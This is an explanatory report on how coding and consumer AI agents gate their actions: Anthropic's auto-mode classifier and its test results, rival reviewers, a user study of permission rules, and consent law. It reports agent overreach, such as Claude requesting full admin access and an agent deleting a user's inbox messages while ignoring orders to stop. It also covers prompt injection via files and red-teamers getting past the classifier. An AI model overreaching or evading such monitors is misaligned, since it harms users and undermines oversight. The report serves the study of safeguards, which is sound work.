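The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's actions and CLAUDE.md, a file of developers' standing instructions for a project. Claude Code removes Claude's explanations and tool results, such as the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic describes this filtering for checks that Claude Code itself sends, but Anthropic's servers now run many checks as part of the session's own requests.

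Auto mode withholds Claude's explanations from the classifier because they might sway its decision. Claude could write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that a branch was definitely its own, and the classifier might approve the action on that basis. Without the explanations, the classifier has to compare the action with what the user wrote.

The classifier isn't shown tool results because they can carry instructions from strangers. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some web address, and Claude tries to follow it. The file can't influence the classifier directly, and the classifier can still block the action because the user never asked Claude to send passwords anywhere. A separate check scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to take control of Claude.

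Anthropic tried adding Claude's text and the tool results to the classifier's input, but this made it worse at catching overreach. When the classifier received only the actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier may be able to recognise danger from an action alone, but it needs the user's messages to tell whether they authorised it.

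The filtering also removes useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and Claude looks up a job number, the classifier can't determine whether Claude found the number or made it up. It also can't see command output that shows whether a code repository is public. It blocks some deletions because the command refers to a folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. Claude can avoid this last problem by writing out the folder's full name.

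Anthropic has filled one of these gaps. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Because the program does this check rather than Claude, the classifier doesn't have to rely on Claude's account.

### How the classifier reads authorisation

An action can help with a task even if the user hasn't authorised it. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked this because the role would have granted much more access than the employee had requested.

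Anthropic's configuration guide divides the classifier's rules by whether the user can override them. A hard rule blocks an action even if the user asks for it. The built-in hard rule covers sending sensitive data outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Most other rules are soft, meaning that a listed exception or an explicit request from the user overrides them.

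A general request doesn't count as explicit permission. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does. "You can force-push" isn't enough either, because the user hasn't said which branch. The classifier's instructions also treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start fixing.

An approval covers one action unless the user says it should continue to apply, which avoids the main fault of ask on first use. When Claude hands part of a task to another agent, the classifier reviews the assignment first. The second agent receives Claude's instructions as though they came from the user, so without this review, an action the user never authorised could look like the user's direct request.

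The classifier applies prohibitions more broadly than approvals. If the user writes "don't push", it should block every push until the user lifts the ban, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. The classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban is lost if Claude Code drops the message containing it when condensing a long conversation.

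Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen, and an ask rule for anything the user always wants to check. These rules are firm, but they match commands literally, so an ask rule for commands beginning with `git push` won't catch `git -C folder push`, which does the same thing. The classifier can recognise both as a push, but it may misjudge.

### When the user gets control back

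A block doesn't normally interrupt the developer's work. Claude gets a reason, usually just the name of the rule, and an instruction not to look for a way around the block. It can then try something safer or ask the developer a question. In the branches example, it might ask whether the developer meant the branches on the server. The developer also gets a notification, and can open a list of blocked actions and let Claude retry one.

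If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Unattended runs originally ended at this point because there was nobody to ask, but now Claude keeps working without running the blocked action. If the classifier fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

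Users find out about wrong refusals and can correct them, but a wrongly approved command is much harder to notice among the many that ran. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. When a request is as vague as "clean up old branches", a clarifying question may be the best protection available, so discouraging it makes users rely more on the classifier.

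### What the March tests found

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude had tried to do something that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. A third test used 1,000 invented attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go.

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
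|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoned check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter alone would have blocked about 850, and the reasoned check cleared all but about 40 of those. But it also cleared some of the dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which more than doubled the share of real overreach that the system missed.

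The 17% is about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only overreach that somebody noticed, and the rate could be different for overreach that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly counted it as authorised by the user. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to the code) as permission for a force-push. In others, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

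It is harder to judge from real use how often auto mode wrongly blocks actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial. Gusto took this as a sign that auto mode blocks at the right time, but the figure doesn't show that because it counts correct and mistaken denials together.

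Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, and arguably a step backward for those who reviewed every action carefully. Anthropic had not yet measured how many dangerous actions ordinary users catch.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

For that measurement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command to record whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured.

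The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
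| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone, and the testers would still have had to answer every prompt. About one command in ten would have got past both. The testers were a weak backup for the classifier. They caught only 5% of the commands it missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that the same commands were hard for both.

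Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't fall. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to insert the command. If people who click quickly also got through more prompts, they would make up more of the later group and exaggerate the decline. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved more than four fifths of the dangerous commands even at the start.

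The main reason to doubt the 13.6% is that the testers had nothing to lose from a bad command in a test environment, while a developer could lose a week's work or a customer's data. People also did much better in Hossain and colleagues' smaller experiment, though judging requests was the whole task there. Developers at work probably catch dangerous commands at a rate somewhere between those in the two experiments. To match the classifier, they would have to catch them more than six times as often as the testers did.

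The planted commands may also have been unusually easy for the classifier. It checks whether an action fits what the user asked for, and a command inserted from outside is likely to look out of place. Real overreach usually comes from the task itself and can look like sensible problem-solving. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the real cases in March, though Anthropic had also improved the system in between.

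Anthropic paid for the trial and sells the product. It didn't publish the commands or say how many harmless ones the classifier blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer can catch more dangerous commands simply by refusing more often, so the 89% is hard to judge without that second figure. The low rate of wrong refusals in March makes it unlikely that extra refusals explain much of the difference, but those tests used Anthropic's own employees and an earlier version.

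Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, found ways past the classifier. Anthropic then strengthened it, and it caught more of their attacks, though not all.

Despite these reservations, the trial is good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers more often than an inattentive person does. If people miss around 86% of bad actions, asking them can be worse than refusing, as it would be for the risky script in the earlier calculation. The trial is much weaker evidence about developers who read each command and know the project well.

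### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, before auto mode became the default. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting records from a company's live database.

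Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

However, users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the work is risky. One Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's article switches from auto mode to checking each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will have more chances for serious damage, and the gap could appear even if both kinds of review were equally good.

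Other differences could bias the comparison against auto mode. Auto mode sessions may run longer and contain more actions, which would give each one more chances to go wrong. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags in each mode. Anthropic didn't report how many sessions it compared. The result is some evidence that auto mode wasn't causing much more harm than manual approval, but poor evidence that switching to auto mode would more than halve a given user's risk.

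Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the trial, because someone who chooses manual approval for a dangerous job is probably paying more attention than a tester answering their fiftieth prompt.

Some users apply the same caution to communication. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code, and checks each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both wanted to decide for themselves what Claude said to others in their name, a reason that would apply even if the classifier were accurate.

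### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Large organisations and people who used Claude through other cloud providers still had to turn it on. Version 2.1.283 then made it the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. That version was out by late September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the next week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

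Unattended runs still start in manual mode unless someone specifies otherwise, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. People who had already chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask once whether they want to switch. Administrators can turn auto mode off for everyone.

According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under the new default than under the old one. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, but these users had chosen auto mode and may have been more active anyway.

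Making auto mode the default means that its tests need to represent a different group of users. People who turned it on had decided they preferred it to approval prompts, but most new users won't make that comparison. Claude Code shows a notice when it first starts a session in auto mode, and users can switch back to manual approval at any time with a keyboard shortcut. Comparing auto mode's reviews with the average user's is a reasonable way to choose a default, but a careful reviewer who misses the notice gives up their own checks without having decided to.

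### What other coding agents do when unsure

Codex, GitHub Copilot and Kiro gained a similar reviewer in 2026. They differ mainly in how they handle actions that the reviewing model can't confidently classify as safe.

| Agent | What the model reviews | If the model is unsure | When the user has to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Actions that the fixed rules and file permissions don't settle | It reasons further, then has to allow or block | After repeated blocks, or when Claude asks |
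| Codex | Requests to act outside the sandbox | It has to approve or deny | When Codex finds no safer way, or after repeated denials |
| GitHub Copilot | Requests to run a command, use a file path or open a web address | The user decides | Whenever the request isn't clearly safe |
| Kiro | Actions that none of the user's rules cover | The user decides | When the model can't decide, or after three steps in a row with a block |

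Codex lets most actions run in a sandbox without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted people under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

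In a separate test on invented cases of overreach, Codex's reviewer denied 90.3% of them. Claude's classifier had similar results, but the companies used different cases, so the comparison doesn't show which is better. Codex's reviewer also cannot affect what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still damage the files it is allowed to edit.

Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's gets the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It doesn't get the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing facts itself, so it could see where a job number came from. It also reads material that might mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers got it to approve commands it shouldn't have. Leaving this material out worked better in Anthropic's comparison, but that result may not apply to a different model with different instructions.

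A Codex user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry. It takes the user's approval into account but can still deny the action if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. As with Claude Code's hard rules, a user who disagrees may have to leave the reviewed mode for the action to run.

Copilot's version, called assisted permissions, became generally available on October 26, 2026. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it lets clearly safe requests through and sends the rest to the user. GitHub hasn't published an error rate or the rules for what counts as clearly safe. *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, warns that the assessment can make mistakes and doesn't replace the user's judgement.

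Kiro can allow an action, block it or ask the user. Amazon released the feature on November 10, 2026 and left it off by default. In a week of internal use, Kiro's permission rules handled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It referred about 2% of those to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. That comes to roughly 60 questions for every 10,000 actions, not counting any that the user's own rules required. Before the change, Kiro had asked the user on 15.8% of tool calls, or 1,580 in 10,000. Giri and Raina don't report how often the model was wrong.

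An agent that asks when it is unsure leaves borderline decisions to the user. People may read prompts more carefully when they are rare, but none of these companies has published a test of that. In Anthropic's trial, testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts may not help much by itself.

What the reviewing model is unsure about probably matters more. If it can't tell whether "old branches" includes the ones on the server, the developer can answer in a few words. If it can't tell what a long script would do, the developer may know even less. A reviewer that asks only when unsure will also miss cases where it is confidently wrong. When Claude's classifier took "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push, it didn't treat the user's consent as uncertain, so a rule to ask when unsure might not have made it ask.

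## Three permission designs tested on people who do not write software

Developers can read the command a coding agent wants to run, even if they can't always tell what it will do. Agents for the general public work through email, calendars and online shops, and many people who supervise them have never typed a command.

### What consumer agents ask for today

OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations, in September 2026, and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers on December 2. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, and the user connects accounts to it. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, the user usually signs in to the account, reviews the services and permissions requested, and authorises them. Some providers include related services in the same request, so OpenAI tells users to review each one.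 This is close to an install-time permission, because the user decides before the agent needs the data for a particular purpose.

Reading then needs little further approval. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports from OpenAI's launch announcement that when the user isn't working with a dot, it reads the connected apps with read-only tools and looks for ways to help. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved.

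OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists up to three settings for connected apps in general. The first has ChatGPT ask before it reads or changes anything, and the second lets it read freely but has it ask before making changes. The third lets it approve low-risk actions on its own, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused. A user who picks this setting relies on OpenAI's judgment of what is low risk. Dots also have custom rules that the user can set and a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

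Approving a login covers much more than approving a purchase. A dot asks before it uses a saved password, but it then stays signed in to the site until the session expires (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). Approving a login for one errand therefore also lets the dot use the site for later errands during that session. ChatGPT Wallet requires a new security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a face or fingerprint scan. But OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely and set standing limits on spending, categories or time periods instead (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026).

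Unify, which makes a competing assistant, already relies mainly on standing rules. The user sets each tool in every connected account to "allow", "ask every time" or "block". Labels such as "Destructive" and "Sensitive data" mark what each tool can do, and risky tools require confirmation by default.

### Why an instruction is not an enforced limit

Users can also just tell an agent what not to do, but that doesn't guarantee it will obey. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to "confirm before acting". In February 2026, it began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

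An instruction like Yue's is only text in the model's input. The same model that chooses the next action has to remember, interpret and apply the instruction. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, points out that the model weighs such an instruction against everything else it has learned, may take a later remark as contradicting it, and may lose it when the software condenses a long conversation. A message telling the model to stop is also only text in its input, so it can fail in the same ways.

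A rule that software enforces, like those in Claude Code, could have held each deletion until Yue answered, even if the model had forgotten or misread her instruction.

### A scripted day with 18 actions

Enforcing a rule helps only if the rule is a good one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, by Ting Yan, tested whether ordinary users write rules that protect them. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The assistant sorted out their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans.

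The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, but the groups made their decisions differently:

- Approving each action (34 people): participants allowed or denied all 18.
- Model review (44 people): a language model had compared each action with the task before the study. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. It had no option to block anything.
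- Standing rules (35 people): before the day began, participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran without a question.

| | Approving each action | Model review | Standing rules |
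|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan found that this group blocked 20 percentage points less than people who approved each action, so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person got through. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model review group.

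The other two groups did better without blocking actions indiscriminately. Required actions went ahead 94.1% of the time when people had to approve each one and 96.9% with model review. Completion was also high in the rules group, where "never" rules blocked 11 of the 385 required actions.

The rules reduced the number of prompts, but it is unclear whether they saved time. On the first day, people using rules took 129 seconds and people approving each action took 142, a 13-second difference that could be due to chance. Setting the rules took about 31 of the 129 seconds, so a second day like the first would take about 98. Yan expects such savings to add up.

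### Where the overreach got through

Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "do it automatically" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask me first" for all four categories, so they had decided nothing in advance.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Participants had therefore explicitly approved nine tenths of the overreach actions that ran.

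The next table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Approving each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
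| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column slightly exaggerates the difference because it leaves out people whose rules had already decided whether the action was allowed. For instance, people who had banned access to private information never saw a request to read their messages, and they would probably have refused it. Most of the gap remains if we count every overreach action, whether or not a prompt appeared. In the rules group, 60% of these actions went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups.

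### Why people chose "ask"

"Ask" is a sensible answer to a question as broad as whether an assistant may delete things, because the scripted day included both a duplicate itinerary the user wanted deleted and an old timesheet the user had never mentioned. Someone who chose "never" for all four categories would have blocked every overreach action, but also six of the 11 required actions, including the ride to the airport.

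People's earlier answers only partly fit this explanation. Before the day began, everyone had considered two examples in each category. When participants in the rules group gave different answers to the two examples, they usually then chose "ask" as the rule (53 of 66 cases). But when they answered "never" to both or "automatically" to both, they chose the matching rule in only half of the 22 cases.

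People were most clearly reluctant to commit to a rule about private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They couldn't know in advance which actions would come up, and many people will someday want an assistant to look up an old message. Participants in Wu and colleagues' survey were similarly reluctant, choosing "ask me next time" for more than half of the data that tasks needed.

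The experiment wasn't designed to show why these people then approved so much more than the others. Perhaps choosing "ask" felt like a precaution already taken, so they saw each prompt as a sign that the rule was working rather than as a new decision. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, since they spent about nine seconds on each prompt, slightly more than the people who approved every action.

Some participants changed their minds. In 56 cases, a prompt was about an overreach action of a kind that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take by itself. Participants approved 24 of these actions. The approvals broke no rule, because "ask" had left the decision open.

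### Whether approved overreach is a mistake

Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, probably because it seemed useful. Someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance", likes the idea and agrees has authorised the purchase, and by their own standard they weren't wrong to grant permission.

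The blocking rates are therefore a better measure of how strictly people held the assistant to the original task than of how often it harmed them. This makes the low figure for standing rules less alarming, but the groups still differed. Excluding the airport call, people who had to approve each action approved 32% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40% for those with model review and 61% for those with standing rules.

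A second measure avoids the problem by comparing outcomes with the preferences each person had stated beforehand. The two matched about 75% of the time when people approved each action and 74% with model review. The standing rules did no better, although users wrote them and the main benefit one would expect is a closer match to their preferences.

Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between the rules group and either of the others. This is understandable, since people who answer a prompt are making the decision. But 33 of the 35 people with standing rules approved at least one action outside the task, so a company couldn't use ratings like these to tell whether its permission design keeps an agent to what the user asked for.

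### How firm the result is

The groups were small, and Yan didn't assign everyone to them at random. Too few of the first 100 people ended up in the rules group, so a later round recruited 21 more for that group alone. People who sign up later may differ from those who came first, but the late recruits can't have created the result, because the gap was wider without them. In that comparison, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved each action and 19 points less than the model review group. But excluding the late recruits leaves only 16 people with standing rules, and the 25-point gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

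The comparison with model review is weaker. Yan corrected for six comparisons, because the more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is that one of them looks convincing by chance. After the correction, the difference from approving each action was still significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from model review was not (p = 0.068, above the usual limit of 0.05). It is reasonable to believe that these rules protected people less than approving each action did, but whether they also did worse than model review is still open.

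The study also doesn't compare people with a model. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but it could only send flagged actions to people for approval, and they approved 46% of them. The classifier in Anthropic's trial of auto mode could block a command by itself. If the study's model had blocked all ten actions it flagged, it would have stopped every overreach but also three required actions (the airport ride and two wanted deletions). Its decisions were also the same for everyone, so the study couldn't measure how a live reviewer's mistakes would affect users.

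Participants also had nothing real at stake. They earned $10 for about 11 minutes, and the $12 for insurance wasn't their money. They might have refused more often if their own money and messages had been involved, or stopped reading the prompts after a few weeks. More than a third of the scripted actions were overreach, presumably a far higher share than a decent product would propose.

The three designs also differed in several ways, including when people decided and how many prompts they saw, so the study can't show that writing the rules made people more lenient. It provides little evidence about narrower rules, such as "Never spend more than $20 without asking," which might suit people who didn't want to ban spending.

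### Matching tools to consequences

A rule about deleting things works only if the software can identify which tools delete things. In the experiment, a researcher assigned every action to the right category by hand. A real agent would have to categorize actions automatically for whatever tools it connects to, so Yan also built and tested software to do this.

The software sits between the agent and its tools. When a tool first becomes available, a language model reads its name, description and inputs, then labels what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anyone besides the user. Each time the agent calls the tool, the software applies the user's rules to those labels. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If a label is missing or the model has low confidence in it, the software prompts the user.

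Three people labelled 120 tools as a reference, in a set that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. On the 100 tools not used to prepare the model's instructions, the model got the main kind of action right for 90% but the complete set of actions right for only 69%. If the model labels a tool as sending messages but misses that it can also delete them, a ban on deleting won't apply to that tool.

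Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and stopped 4% of those it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The effect was limited because only three of the 120 tools fell below the model's confidence threshold. The model also gave five of ten ambiguous tools different action labels when it classified them repeatedly, so the same rule could cover a tool after one classification and miss it after another.

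These error rates come from hard cases and should be lower for everyday tools. But the test assumed that tool descriptions were honest. The developer of a malicious tool could describe it as a calendar helper and not mention that it sends messages. Yan concludes that the software isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

Even with better labels, the software would still classify the tool rather than the particular request. A mail tool that can archive, forward and delete gets the same labels whether the agent is filing a receipt or emptying the inbox. A user who bans deletion may therefore lose the filing as well, and one who chooses "ask" gets a prompt for both. This pushes people back towards "ask", which had little effect in the experiment.

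Yan suggests offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones, and showing people examples of the requests a rule would send back to them for approval before they choose it. Such rules need software that reads the details of each request, which is easy in some cases. To enforce a spending limit of the kind OpenAI has in mind, the software only has to compare the price with a number the user chose, and to enforce a list of approved recipients, it only has to match an address. A rule about private information can't be checked with such a simple comparison, so a model would still have to judge what a message contains.

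## Is a predicted permission still the user's decision?

In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules felt about as much in control as everyone else, but the outcomes matched their stated preferences no better. "Control" can mean at least four things:

- setting the rule that decides a request;
- knowing what the system decided;
- being able to reverse the decision;
- getting the outcome one wanted.

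A predictor can improve the outcome while weakening the first two. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests for a traveller's data over several trips, and she would refuse 30 of them if she thought about each one. When the agent asks every time, she skims the prompts and approves 12 of those 30. A predictor trained on answers she gave carefully allows only four of the 30, but it also refuses three requests she wanted to allow. (These numbers are invented.)

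| Kind of control | Approving each request | Using the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | She decides case by case | The model infers a rule she has never seen |
| Knowing what the system decided | Every request appears on her screen | She has to look in a log |
| Reversing the decision | She can stop further sharing | She can stop further sharing once she notices |
| Getting the outcome she wanted | 12 mistakes | 7 mistakes |

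The predictor makes five fewer mistakes, but the user may never learn that a hotel site got her calendar. How much control she has lost depends on how much the prompts gave her, which wasn't much if she barely read them.

### The case for letting a model decide

In *Murky Consent*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2024) argues that most consent to data collection is a fiction, because people have neither the time nor the knowledge to give it properly. He cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year. He says that even his own privacy decisions, despite his expertise, rest on "a wild guess". Stricter consent rules produce more requests, so people think less about each one.

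More careful reading wouldn't solve everything either. Privacy self-management means protecting people by letting them decide about their own data. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, objects that the costs and benefits of a disclosure depend on how it combines with others. A hotel may learn the dates of a trip, a taxi firm the home address, and a kennel that the dog will be away. Anyone who combined these ordinary disclosures would know when the house was empty. Software that handles every request could in principle notice this, but Wu and colleagues' predictor judges each item separately.

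The best argument for learned policies is that they save users' attention for the decisions that need it. Someone who reads 20 important requests properly has more control than someone who clicks through 100. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) applies this principle to website consent, proposing an assistant that would settle routine choices, pass unclear or risky ones to the user, and let the user review its reasons and override it. This would work only if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, and Anthropic's trial gives some reason to doubt that they will.

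Many people want to delegate when there are a lot of decisions. In *Decide Yourself or Delegate*, Marky, Stöver and colleagues (2024) asked 1,126 people about privacy assistants for smart devices in their own home or a friend's. The assistant could ask about every decision, recommend an answer or decide by itself. When there was more than one decision an hour, all groups preferred the assistant that decided by itself. When decisions were rare and the devices were in someone else's home, people who were highly motivated to protect their privacy preferred to be asked.

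An AI agent can easily need more than one decision an hour. But the situations studied were imagined, and wanting fewer prompts doesn't mean accepting whatever the assistant decides. Marky and colleagues also cite earlier interviews in which people generally cared more about keeping control than about avoiding overload.

Solove doubts that software can automate consent well. He writes that refusing everything is easy to automate, but weighing a risk against a benefit depends on the circumstances. He was discussing tools such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that sent every website the same request. A learned policy can treat an airline differently from an advertiser, which answers part of his objection. But predictors work worst for the people whose answers vary most with the circumstances.

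### Consent is an act, not a forecast

Solove borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", which "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Predicting that someone would consent doesn't have this effect. If a neighbour correctly guesses that a car's owner would lend it and takes it without asking, the owner may not mind, but the neighbour still had no permission. By this argument, even a predictor that was always right would not produce consent.

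One defense of predicted permission is that the user already consented by turning the assistant on. People delegate to human assistants in the same way, and those assistants also have to guess. This defense works well for the details of a task the user has assigned, but less well for disclosures the user never considered.

Solove uses American video privacy law to show how broad consent can go wrong. The law once required companies to get a person's consent each time they disclosed which video that person had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress let a single consent cover all of a person's viewing for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran argues that people who agree this way may not think about the videos they would rather keep private. Someone who turns on a permission assistant has even less idea which requests will come up.

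Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would recognise consent only if the company had reliable evidence that the person understood what they were agreeing to. They suggest comprehension checks like those in online training courses. Neither a click made out of fatigue nor a predicted permission would meet that standard. Delegation might come closer if users first had to say correctly what the assistant would do with a few sample requests.

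### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out the conditions for valid consent in Article 4(11). Applied to a predicted permission, they work out as follows:

- Freely given: the person has a real choice and suffers no penalty for refusing. Prediction neither helps nor hurts here, because this depends mainly on the company asking.
- Specific: the person can choose separately for each purpose. A general instruction to "handle my permissions" doesn't do this.
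- Informed: the person knows who wants the data, what for, and that they can withdraw consent. A user who never sees the request knows none of this.
- Unambiguous: the person makes a statement or takes a clear affirmative action. Recital 32 says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count.

Article 7 adds that the company must be able to demonstrate the consent, and that withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

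*SoK* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025) reviews 39 papers on AI privacy assistants and concludes that consent "cannot be fully automated" because it requires affirmative action. An assistant that recommends a choice and waits for the user to confirm it, as Liu and colleagues' did, could still meet that requirement. Freiberger treats the legal limit as an open question and suggests presenting the assistant as decision support, not as the user's legal proxy. But his assistant would make routine choices without the user, so calling it decision support doesn't resolve the legal question.

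An AI agent also cannot legally consent for someone. Spain's data protection authority said in February 2026 that agents are technical means of processing data, not "autonomous legal actors", according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The organisation that deploys the agent stays responsible.

However, many permissions don't depend on consent in this legal sense. Morel and colleagues give the example of a banking app, which can forward account details to make a transfer because the customer's contract requires it. An airline can often rely on similar grounds for a passport number. A predicted "allow" may therefore be lawful without being consent. The consent rules matter more for optional uses, such as tracking for advertising.

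A proposed change to the GDPR, Article 88b, would have given software a larger role. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the European Commission's draft of November 2025 would have required websites to let people give or refuse consent by automated, machine-readable means, and to respect those choices once technical standards existed. Supporters include the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) and two Berlin researchers, whose open letter is described in ECDF's *Researchers counter advertising industry*. They favour "consent agents", which let users set their preferences once for all websites.

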